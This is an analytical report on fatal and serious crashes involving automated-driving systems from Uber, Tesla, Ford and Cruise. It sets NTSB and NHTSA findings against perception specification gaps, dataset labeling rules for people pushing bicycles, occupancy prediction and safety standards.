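None of these recommendations involves changing training data, object classes or path prediction. For Tempe, one likely reason is that Uber had already changed its prediction rules by the time NTSB finished its report. That doesn't explain Williston, where NTSB observed that Level 2 systems couldn't reliably detect crossing traffic and recommended keeping them away from it instead of improving their detection. This was the quicker remedy, since carmakers already had the map data. Sumwalt also acknowledged that a "vision test" for automated driving would be hard to develop.

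NTSB repeated two older recommendations, H-13-30 and H-13-31, which ask NHTSA to set standards for radio links between vehicles and then require the equipment on all new vehicles. With this equipment on both vehicles, the truck would have broadcast its position, speed and heading, and the Tesla could have detected that it was crossing without recognizing it in a camera image. NTSB wrote that the technology might have affected the outcome at Williston. It cited a simulation study in which such a system, designed for intersections, prevented 19 to 35 percent of straight crossing-path crashes when both vehicles had it. But NHTSA's proposed rule of early 2017 left out heavy trucks, so it would not have covered the truck that Brown hit.

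### What Uber's classifier learned from

NTSB's reports don't support the claim that Tempe happened because the training data contained too few people pushing bicycles, an explanation similar to the one NHTSA gave for Williston. The reports list the classes and describe the rules for predicting paths, but they contain no audit of Uber's training data. Nobody outside the company has published how many people pushing bicycles the data contained, how many of the images were taken at night, or which label Uber's annotators gave to a person with a bicycle.

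The recorded labels don't establish a gap in Uber's training data either. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles might well switch between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", as Uber's did. But so might one trained on plenty of examples, if it received too few laser returns from a distant person or combined its sensor data badly. An audit could distinguish these explanations, for example by testing the same software on people pushing bicycles in daylight and at close range. Until someone publishes one, a gap in Uber's data remains a plausible guess, so the table lists a data gap only for Williston.

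### Human error, safety culture or specification

Prosecutors treated the Tempe crash as one person's failure. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, who had reviewed the case, said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

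Human error explains a lot in both crashes, since attentive people could probably have prevented them, but it doesn't explain why the cars needed a person to intervene. Focusing on it also makes the operator's lapse look more personal than it was, because automation complacency is common. NTSB Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg, who stressed the operator's phone use in his statement on Tempe, also called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

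The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The term only partly fits the operator, because she could have put her phone away, though she had no say in the braking rules or in Uber's decision to put one person in the car.

The NTSB listed organizational failures at Uber as contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division rarely checked on its operators, tested them for drugs only sporadically, and had neither a corporate safety plan nor anyone with a background in safety management. Arizona's rules didn't make up for this. The state required a written statement only from companies testing without a person in the car, so Uber didn't have to submit one.

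Poor safety management explains why so many protections were missing at once, and why Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers while its software had no goal for them. It explains the Williston crash less well, because NHTSA found that Tesla had considered driver misuse during development, and one company's culture can't account for a limitation that the whole industry shared. "Inadequate safety culture" is also broad enough to fit almost any accident after the fact, and an engineer can't tell from it which requirement to add.

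Unlike the other two accounts, the specification-failure account explains how Tesla's system could work as designed and still drive the car under a trailer, and why different manufacturers' cars had the same weakness. But it explains little about the Uber operator's phone use or the truck driver's failure to yield, and it doesn't cover the wrong labels Uber's system gave Herzberg, which were performance failures.

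A more serious objection to this account is NTSB's reasoning that developers should expect gaps in perception and cover them with other protections. If so, Uber's mistake was more the missing backup than the missing goal. The tests of Volvo's emergency braking support this view, since that system would have worked without any change to Uber's prediction rules.

The Williston crash shows a limit of this argument. The Tesla's adaptive cruise control, collision warning and automatic emergency braking all relied on the same forward camera and radar, so they were not independent layers of protection. None of them responded to the crossing truck, which left only the driver to avoid it.

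## Did the same kinds of gap appear in later crashes?

Less than three years after Joshua Brown's death, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer in Florida, killing its driver. Investigators have since examined cars with newer sensors and another manufacturer's system, which allows a check on which gaps were specific to the Tempe and Williston crashes.

| Place and date | System | What the car hit | Deaths |
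|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Tesla Autopilot | A crash attenuator in front of a concrete barrier | 1 |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Tesla Autopilot | The side of a crossing semitrailer | 1 |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | Cruise driverless car | A pedestrian whom another car had just hit | 0 |
| Rimrock, Arizona, November 2023 | Tesla Full Self-Driving | A pedestrian | 1 |
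| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | A stopped SUV | 1 |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | A stopped car, which it pushed into another | 2 |

All of these except the Cruise car were Level 2 systems, so a human was supposed to be watching the road.

### Another crossing trailer

At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway in Delray Beach to cross the southbound lanes of US Highway 441 and turn left. A Tesla Model 3 in the right-hand lane, doing 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. The Tesla lost its roof and coasted on for about 1,680 feet. The truck driver felt a push, got out, saw scuff marks but no car, and reported a hit-and-run to his company.

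The Model 3 had eight cameras, three of them facing forward, and a radar. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking had much the same scope as those in Brown's car. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed either function to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed, and that the camera and radar both had to detect an object before the car would brake.

Tesla also told investigators that the newer hardware's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat", and that its detections never matched the radar data. "Consistently" suggests that the cameras detected the truck some of the time, which nobody could establish for the Williston crash. But automatic braking required the cameras and radar to agree, so intermittent detection by the cameras alone couldn't trigger it. In 2016 Tesla had announced that its cars would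 learn to brake on radar alone. The NTSB doesn't say in its account what became of that plan or whether it ever applied to the Model 3.

The Delray Beach crash also weakens Tesla's first explanation for Williston, that Autopilot missed a white trailer against a bright sky. It happened in clear weather four minutes before civil twilight, when the sky was still nearly dark. Low contrast may still have contributed at Williston, but a Tesla could evidently miss a crossing trailer even without a bright sky behind it.

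The Model 3's camera recorded video, from which NTSB estimated that the truck was crossing at about 11 mph. That allows a firmer version of the timing estimate for Williston, where nobody knew the truck's speed. The Tesla hit the trailer about 42 feet behind the truck's front bumper, so the front of the truck had crossed the car's line about 2.6 seconds earlier. The car was then about 80 meters away, and at a steady 7 m/s² it needed 68 meters to stop:

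30.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 68 m

A car that reacted only once the truck was in front of it could therefore have stopped just in time if its software decided within about 0.4 seconds. Reliably recognizing an obstacle in the lane would probably have been enough at Delray Beach, whereas at Williston the car might have had to predict the truck's path to stop.

The main gap was the same scenario gap as at Williston, since Tesla's requirements for emergency braking still left out crossing vehicles. The gap in operating limits also remained, since Autopilot worked on this road even though the five miles around the crash site had 34 intersecting roads and driveways. The driver had switched on the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before impact. At that speed the car would have waited about 25 seconds before first reminding him to hold the wheel, so the monitoring could not have helped him even if it had worked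 perfectly.

This time NTSB criticized the handling of operating limits more directly. It again gave the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. But it listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers apply such restrictions. It didn't list Autopilot's failure to detect the truck as a factor.

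### A barrier at the end of a lane

The Mountain View crash came five days after the one in Tempe. A Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 on Autopilot when it drifted left into a gore, the paved triangle between a highway and an exit ramp. It followed the gore to the end and struck a crash attenuator, a device that cushions the impact for cars that run into the end of a barrier, at 71 mph. Another crash had wrecked the attenuator 11 days earlier, and nobody had repaired it.

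NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020) reports that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of limitations in its vision software. The collision avoidance systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator". With nothing detected ahead, the cruise control accelerated the car toward the higher speed the driver had set earlier.

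Leaving the lane was a performance failure, because Autosteer is meant to keep the car in its lane. Failing to detect the attenuator was a specification gap, at least on NTSB's account of the design. NTSB doesn't publish the list of objects the system could recognize, so it is hard to say whether attenuators were missing from the taxonomy or the software discarded most stationary objects.

The attenuator crash is harder for Tesla to explain than the trailer crashes were. Tesla and NHTSA had both described a function in cars like Brown's that braked for stationary obstacles. The trailer's height might explain why that function missed the trailer Brown hit, but an attenuator stands on the pavement, and this crash happened at 9:27 in the morning. The Model X was two model years newer than Brown's car, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, either the function was much narrower than those descriptions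 suggest or it failed in conditions that should have suited it.

NTSB also treated perception differently at Mountain View. Its statement of probable cause begins with Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and then mentions the driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone. At Williston, it had discussed the collision avoidance systems under factors that didn't affect the crash. The difference is reasonable, because at Williston the truck driver created the danger and the car failed to respond, whereas at Mountain View the automation created it.

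In H-20-1, one of the resulting recommendations, NTSB came closer to asking for a perception requirement than in anything it issued after Tempe or Williston. It asked NHTSA to extend its new-car tests to "common obstacles", and gave traffic safety hardware and the profiles of crossing vehicles as examples.

### Stopped cars above 65 mph

Both BlueCruise crashes involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode at night. In San Antonio, the car was traveling at 75 mph on Interstate 10 when it hit a stationary Honda SUV in the center lane. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, the other car was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 when it hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had apparently broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

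A stopped car directly ahead should be the easiest case for these systems. Its rear faces the camera, and NHTSA's older tests already included a stopped vehicle ahead as one of their three situations. But the tests did not cover higher speeds. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) lists the top speeds at which the testing organizations had checked automatic emergency braking against a stopped vehicle in cars of this generation: 25 mph in both American programs and about 50 mph in the European one. The Mach-E did well in all three programs.

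Ford also designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected them. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. So the cruise control may respond to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, but not to one that broke down ten minutes earlier. Ford made this exception for the same reason Uber delayed braking, which was to avoid false alarms. At long range, the sensors may mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car.

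This gap was therefore explicit, unlike most of those at Tempe and Williston. Ford knew about it and had a reason for it. In the owner's manual, Ford warned customers that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but didn't mention that the car would ignore stopped vehicles when traveling above 65 mph.

Ford had done what NTSB asked other carmakers to do after Williston and enforced the operating limits in software. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on certain highways that have entry and exit ramps and that Ford has mapped in detail. This restriction kept the system away from crossing trucks but not from broken-down vehicles, and both crashes happened on such highways. Hands-free mode also allowed speeds of up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel while the cruise control ignored stopped cars. The speed limit in San Antonio was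 70 mph.

According to Ford's manual, emergency braking, the intended backup, could detect moving and stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, although darkness might degrade it. But Ford told investigators that it didn't expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. The NTSB called the information in the manual "somewhat conflicting" and said it was unclear whether anyone should have expected the car to brake.

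### Two seconds of data from Philadelphia

The San Antonio car's main recording module stored nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The Philadelphia car's module worked. It recorded the nearest vehicle that the combined camera and radar system reported in the Ford's path. NTSB's data can be set against the Elantra's actual distance, which for most rows is calculated here from the recorded speeds:

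| Seconds before impact | Distance to the stopped Elantra | What the system reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 64 m, then 57 m | A moving car 71 m ahead, well to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 m down to 19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | 13 m | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 | 6 m | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead |

The moving car was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It was farther away than the Elantra, so distance alone doesn't explain why the system reported the Genesis and not the Elantra. The module recorded only the vehicle it identified as leading the Ford, so the system may have been tracking others. But for the next full second it reported no vehicle, while the Elantra was straight ahead and getting closer.

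The Ford's forward camera also stored a picture one second before impact. It shows a car about 100 feet away in the Ford's lane and what appears to be a person standing to its left. The camera's software recorded no threat at any point. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar alone.

Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the recorded level was 0 throughout. With 0.4 seconds left, even instant braking at 1 g would have reduced the speed by only about 9 mph. Much as in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, the system was built to wait for its sensors to agree, and it did nothing because the camera contributed nothing.

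The Mach-E's emergency braking could respond to pedestrians only up to 50 mph. Ford had not required it to respond at 72 mph to someone standing beside a broken-down car, although people often get out after a breakdown. Both men who died in Philadelphia were outside their cars or getting out.

The cruise control's behavior was a specification gap, since Ford had excluded the situation. The emergency braking system's failure to recognize the Elantra is harder to classify. It was a performance failure if the requirement comes from the manual, but a known limit of the technology if it comes from Ford's statement to the investigators. "Performance failure" seems the fairer description, because the manual is the better guide to what Ford had promised and it gave no maximum speed for stopped vehicles. Even so, a better-written requirement would not have made this camera recognize a dark car at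 60 meters.

SAE explicitly defines Level 2 systems as unable to recognize or respond to some events, which it leaves to the driver, so one could argue that none of this was Ford's responsibility. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using her phone. The San Antonio driver was looking at the navigation screen, on a straight road where the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. But drivers can compensate for a gap only if they know about it, and NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard coming and still expected the automation to deal with it.

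In its statement on San Antonio, NTSB listed the failure of Ford's system to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor. In its statement on Philadelphia, NTSB didn't mention detection and instead blamed Ford for letting the car go so fast, because the function that limits cruising speed to near the posted limit was optional. Speed did matter more in Philadelphia. NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash. The omission of detection is still a little odd, since almost everything the investigators learned about it came from Philadelphia.

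NTSB's recommendations followed the same pattern as after Williston. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to restrict speeding, but it did not ask Ford to change the 65 mph rule. David Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending and that Ford said it would take NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration".

### What counts as watching the road

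The BlueCruise cars' second perception system, which monitored the driver, also had a gap. Tesla's Autopilot had judged attention by the torque a driver applied to the steering wheel. In hands-free mode, Ford instead used a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver was looking. The software divided the driver's surroundings into zones and counted only gaze toward the windshield as attention. It defined distraction as looking elsewhere continuously for more than five seconds.

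Each crash involved a kind of inattention that this definition left out. The San Antonio driver kept switching between the road and the navigation screen, looking at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset the five-second timer, so in the last five seconds before the crash the car gave no alert and rated him attentive. In Philadelphia, the camera image shows the driver holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel, in line with the road. The software recorded her as looking at the windshield for the full five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence.

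The gaze tracking may well have been accurate in both cars. Ford wanted to know whether the driver was paying attention, but it required its software to measure the direction of the driver's eyes. The software had no separate zone for a phone held up in front of the windshield, much as Uber's had no suitable class for a woman pushing a bicycle. The NTSB asked Ford to make the system add up short glances and distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it.

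### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) automates more of the driving than Autopilot but, despite its name, needs a supervising driver. The Verge (2024) reported that a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes and feds want answers* (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four FSD crashes, including the one in Rimrock, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

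On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. It has not concluded that the cars have a defect. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents still to analyze.

FSD detects the road using cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating that software. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records show further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

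Tesla started work on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla had the most reason to claim a large benefit, but its own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. The update apparently wouldn't have affected the other six.

NHTSA's document on the FSD crashes doesn't describe the training data, so it isn't enough to determine whether more data solves the problem seen at Williston. Any answer has to rest partly on how learning from images works. Tesla has collected data from its customers' cars for years, so a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation for these crashes than it was with a dataset of vehicle rears.

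More examples help when the image still contains the information. A network trained on thousands of hazy pictures of cars will recognize cars in haze better than one trained only on clear pictures. If glare has washed out the image completely, an empty road and a road with a person on it may produce nearly the same pixels, and no number of examples can teach a network to tell them apart. Suppose one in 500 such images contains a hidden obstacle. A network trained to be right as often as possible will then report a clear road every time and be right 99.8 percent of the time.

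For such images the car needs a different requirement that covers what to do when it can't see, which might be to slow down or to warn the driver several seconds ahead. Tesla had such a requirement, at least for warnings, so the late alerts look more like a performance failure than a specification gap. Whether Tesla's definition of poor visibility included low sun and blowing dust is not public. If it didn't, there is still a specification gap, but in the list of conditions rather than the list of objects.

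Radar might have helped in fog or dust, but it has trouble with anything that has little speed along the road, including a pedestrian who is standing still or walking across. The nine crashes don't show whether FSD now handles crossing trailers in clear weather, because NHTSA selected them for poor visibility.

### A collision in the wrong class

The Cruise crash is the only one in this report in which nobody was supposed to be driving. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over toward the side of the road, dragging her underneath.

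The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic would have been sensible. With a person under the car, the only acceptable behavior was to stay still. As in Tempe, the system assigned a class and then followed the behavior attached to it, but here it classified a collision instead of an object. The misclassification was a performance failure, but the lack of a check for a person under the car before it moved again looks like a specification gap, since some collisions with pedestrians will leave someone there.

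### Which gaps recurred

Crossing traffic is the clearest repeat. Delray Beach reproduced Williston almost exactly, with newer sensors and a requirement that still left crossing trucks out.

The stopped cars, the attenuator and the crossing trailers all had little or no speed along the road, so a radar could hardly distinguish them from signs and bridges. Tesla and Ford both chose to distrust such radar signals to avoid braking for nothing, and both relied on a camera to confirm which ones came from obstacles in the car's path. The crashes largely involved obstacles that the cameras failed to confirm. This is an interpretation, and it is less secure for Mountain View than for the other crashes, because NTSB's findings on Mountain View don't include what the radar registered.

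The gap in operating limits recurred at Delray Beach but not in the Ford crashes. Ford had made progress by closing the gap for hands-free driving, but the crashes that followed involved a hazard that occurs on every kind of road.

None of these investigations found software that, like Uber's, discarded an object's tracking history when its class changed or had no goal for pedestrians crossing midblock. This is weak evidence that other companies avoided these faults, because the official accounts of the Tesla and Ford crashes contain very little about how the software predicted movement. They describe what the sensors detected and what the brakes did. NTSB described Uber's prediction rules in detail because Uber explained them. However, Ford's rule about vehicles never seen moving shows that an object's recorded past can still determine whether a car responds to it.

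A gap in the training data has been documented only for the Williston crash. Any of the later systems may have a similar gap, but no investigator has published an audit of their training data.

### Why these crashes give no rate

Calculating how often such gaps cause crashes would mean dividing the number of crashes with a system switched on by the distance driven with it on, but reliable figures aren't available for either.

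Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was active in the 30 seconds before impact. Ford reported 35 incidents up to the end of 2025, three of them fatal. But a company can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post by the driver on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB's investigators called. NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't include all such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to underreporting.

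The number of miles driven with these systems on is also missing. After Williston, NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report it. NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 because it found NHTSA's response unacceptable. The replacement recommendation covers what cars must record in a crash and doesn't mention miles.

Even total mileage would be the wrong denominator for a particular gap, because crashes should be compared with the number of times cars encountered the relevant situation. Two fatal crashes would be alarming if BlueCruise cars travelling above 65 mph had come upon a hundred stopped vehicles, but much less so if they had come upon a million. NTSB gives no such count, and crash reports can't provide it because they leave out encounters in which the driver steered around the stopped car or the system braked in time.

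The NTSB also investigates only a few road crashes, often because they raise a new question about technology, so its reports will contain more striking failures of automation than a random sample of crashes would.

Comparing whole fleets avoids some of these problems. NTSB cites a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared Nissans and BMWs with Level 2 systems to the same or similar cars with only crash avoidance features, and found that the Level 2 systems did not lower the crash rate. A study like this can show whether a system reduces crashes overall, but it can't distinguish crashes into crossing trailers from crashes into stopped cars. The vehicles in this study were also all older than the Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

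## Can the missing requirements be written down before a crash?

Nearly two years before the Tempe crash, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) defined the class "person" to explicitly include people pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was doing when she was hit. The paper describes a public collection of street images for training and testing perception software.

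So at least one relevant rule was easy to write. It is harder to say whether written rules can prevent such crashes. A fair test of any remedy is whether it would have shown, before the Tempe crash, that Uber's software had no reliable response to someone walking a bicycle across the road and, before the Williston crash, that Tesla's had no reliable response to a trailer crossing the highway.

### How datasets label a person pushing a bicycle

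A detector usually learns from images or lidar scans in which human annotators have marked every object and given it a class. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) calls such datasets "foundational building blocks" of automated vehicles, alongside hardware and algorithms. The annotators work from written instructions, which are often the closest thing a perception system has to a specification of its classes.

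The instructions disagree about a person pushing a bicycle:

| Dataset or labeling guide | Label for the person | What happens to the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Person | Labeled separately as a bicycle |
| Waymo Open Dataset | Pedestrian | Left out of the pedestrian's label |
| nuScenes | Pedestrian | Gets its own box, which leaves the person out |
| Scale AI's guide | Pedestrian with object | Shares one box with the person |
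| MicroVision | Pedestrian | Labeled separately as a vehicle |
| SemanticKITTI | Bicyclist | Becomes part of the bicyclist |

Cityscapes labels someone a "person" if they would rely mainly on their legs to move. This includes someone standing beside a bicycle with both legs on the same side of it. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces similar rules from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Those rules classify anyone riding a bicycle as a cyclist and anyone pushing one as a pedestrian.

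Scale AI, a data-labeling contractor, has a class for pedestrians with large objects, and draws one box around the pedestrian and the bicycle. It also contributed to nuScenes, a dataset published by the driverless car developer Aptiv, and says its work included deciding on the taxonomy and developing the annotators' instructions. So a labeling contractor can write part of a perception specification.

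*MicroVision* (2026) introduces a dataset of pedestrians, bicycles and e-scooters, and labels a person and the bicycle they are pushing separately, as a pedestrian and a vehicle. But its only classes for a vehicle without a rider are "stationary bicycle" and "stationary e-scooter", so the moving bicycle would apparently count as stationary.

*SemanticKITTI* (2019) is the exception. It labels individual lidar points, and its "bicyclist" class covers anyone riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one. It has no separate class for riders because a single lidar scan contains too few points to tell whether a person is on the vehicle. This is reasonable given the sensor, but it lets the sensor's limits determine which labels count as correct, so a model that labeled Herzberg a bicyclist would have been right by this standard.

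### What the label teaches

During training, the software adjusts the detector to reduce the difference between its output and the annotator's label. If the detector classifies someone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, training under Waymo's rule adjusts it toward "pedestrian", whereas training on the same image under SemanticKITTI's rule would adjust it toward "cyclist". The sensor data are identical, so only the written rule determines which output counts as a mistake.

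The rule also determines which part of the scene the detector associates with the class. Waymo labels boxes with four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A bicycle without a rider fits none of them, so a detector trained only on these boxes treats the pushed bicycle as background. Scale AI's shared box includes the bicycle, so the wheels and frame help identify the class. In a system like Uber's, which uses an object's class to set its goal, this choice can determine whether the software predicts that someone will cross the road or ride along it.

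Inconsistent labels have their own effect. Suppose annotators call 60 percent of people pushing bicycles pedestrians and the rest cyclists, and the images give no clue as to which annotator did the labeling. Detectors commonly train by minimizing a quantity called cross-entropy. If the detector gives "pedestrian" the probability *p*, its average loss on these images is

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

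which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. The detector has then learned to be undecided. A slight change in the person's pose or distance can push *p* below one half, and the reported class flips. Nobody outside Uber knows whether this happened with its training data, but it shows how an unclear rule could produce a label that keeps changing.

According to *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), a common rule for borderline cases is that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. This rule is easy to apply to a sharp photograph but much harder to apply to a distant figure at night. *Ambiguous Annotations* shows one rider who could also be a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and predicts that annotators will always interpret some cases differently.

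Even clear rules don't guarantee correct labels. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* reports that Waymo's labels often violate the company's own guidelines. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes a case from another dataset where an annotator labeled a scooter rider as a pedestrian and left out the scooter.

Software can now check some of this. In *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*, one AI model marks the objects in an image, and another compares the result with the written guidelines and lists missing objects and false detections. They repeat this until a controller predicts that further rounds won't help. Because Waymo's labels were unreliable, the researchers assembled 130 images whose labels followed the guidelines exactly, then drew 101 at random for the test.

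The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but it also shows two errors. In one image, the system left out a handheld umbrella because it misapplied a rule about objects longer than two meters. In another, it corrected one cyclist mislabeled as a pedestrian but left a second mislabeled. Each image took an average of 2.66 rounds of three model calls, at about 1.1 seconds per call, or nearly nine seconds in all. That is far too slow for driving, but the system can audit a dataset for less than a cent per image.

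### Would a labeling rule have exposed the gaps?

Some of the requirements missing in the Tempe crash could have been written down beforehand. Writing a labeling rule would have required someone at Uber to decide how to classify a person pushing a bicycle. Testing the classifier against that decision might then have revealed the performance failure. It would not have revealed that the software assigned pedestrians no goal of crossing midblock or that it discarded an object's tracking history when the object's class changed, because labeling rules cover what an object is and leave its movement to other parts of the software.

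They can include some information about movement, though. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes writing labeling rules as formal requirements. In its example, people pushing bicycles or scooters count as pedestrians, and annotators are asked to mark wheelchair users so that the software can treat them as exceptions when it predicts speed. Engineers who write such exceptions must at least think about how each kind of person moves. A similar entry for people walking bicycles might have led engineers to ask where those people could be going.

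A class definition would have helped very little in the Williston crash. Cityscapes counts a truck's trailer as part of the truck, and *Argoverse* (2019), which describes another driving dataset, has a class for trailers. But neither definition sets a minimum number of side views, so a dataset with only rear views could satisfy both. Tesla would have needed a coverage requirement to expose the gap in its data, for instance that each class include vehicles seen from every direction from which the car might approach them. Anyone could have checked a dataset of rear views against that requirement in an afternoon.

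Coverage is weakest for rare objects, which datasets often drop from their class lists. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains how its 23 classes became 10 for the detection benchmark. The researchers merged similar classes and removed any with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The removed classes included animals, debris, strollers and wheelchairs. The cut makes statistical sense, because it is hard to train or score a detector on a handful of examples, but it means that a detector can rank first on the benchmark without ever detecting a wheelchair.

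### Detecting filled space instead of named objects

Occupancy prediction is one way around an incomplete list of object classes, because it detects obstacles without classifying them. It divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is occupied. A stroller, a fallen ladder and a cow all occupy voxels, so the planner can avoid them even if they fit no class.

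Developers can train such a network without naming every object. They drive a car with lidar through a street, combine the scans from many moments into a dense three-dimensional picture, and use it as the correct answer for what the cameras saw. Combining scans smears moving objects across the picture, so developers often use annotated boxes to line up the scans of each one. Because the boxes come from a list of classes, the network may learn unlabeled moving objects worst.

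An occupancy grid alone would have changed little in Tempe, because a grid that records only which voxels are full represents a walking woman as a series of stationary obstacles. Uber's software treated anything it classified as "other" in much the same way.

Some occupancy methods also estimate how the contents of each voxel move. At nearly 6 feet (1.8 meters) per second, Herzberg would have crossed four or five 0.4-meter voxels in one second. That is enough to show sideways movement before the system classifies her as a bicycle or a pedestrian. Trackers that link detections regardless of class, and Uber's later fix, also keep this information about movement, using a different method.

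Tesla said the radar signature of the trailer in the Williston crash would have resembled that of an overhead sign. In a three-dimensional grid, the two occupy voxels at different heights, because the trailer fills the space in front of the windshield and the sign fills only space well above the car's roof. The underside of the trailer was about 3 feet above the road, whereas a bridge usually leaves 14 feet or more of clearance.

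Telling them apart in time is still difficult. At 80 meters, a height difference of 11 feet spans about 2.4 degrees, about the same angle as a 4 percent change in the road's slope. Research grids also commonly reach only 40 or 50 meters from the car. A Tesla doing 74 mph that began braking at 7 m/s² with 50 meters left would still have hit the trailer at about 44 mph. Occupancy prediction therefore addresses the right problem at Williston, but it would need a much longer range than many research systems have.

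Other methods look for unfamiliar objects directly. A network might flag any part of the image that fits none of its classes well, or that differs strongly from its training images. Researchers often report the false positive rate of such methods when they detect 95 percent of the pixels belonging to unknown objects. In a two-megapixel image, a rate of 1 percent can mean 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels, some of which may form a patch on the road ahead. The 5 percent of pixels missed can also make up an entire small object. A planner needs error rates per object and per mile, which pixel scores don't provide.

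### What the standards ask for

The three standards most relevant to these gaps did not exist in their present form at the time of the crashes. They require developers to justify their choices but do not list objects that every car must recognize.

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must look for triggering conditions, reduce the hazard in known scenarios, and search for unknown hazardous ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves and must justify them.

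UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organization UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. For perception, the developer has to define which things the system distinguishes and argue that this set adequately covers the operating domain. The standard includes long lists of prompts so that developers must at least consider what they leave out.

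ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like any other safety-related component, with its own requirements, checks against them and maintenance. Developers have to consider whether the data are complete and representative enough for the intended use, but the standard doesn't specify how many side views of trailers a dataset needs.

This approach, if applied honestly, would probably have exposed the gap in Tempe. Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, so a reviewer who asked for a list of foreseeable hazards and the software's response to each would have found no adequate response to jaywalkers. The same exercise could have revealed the rule on tracking history, which would not show up in a labeling guide or crash test.

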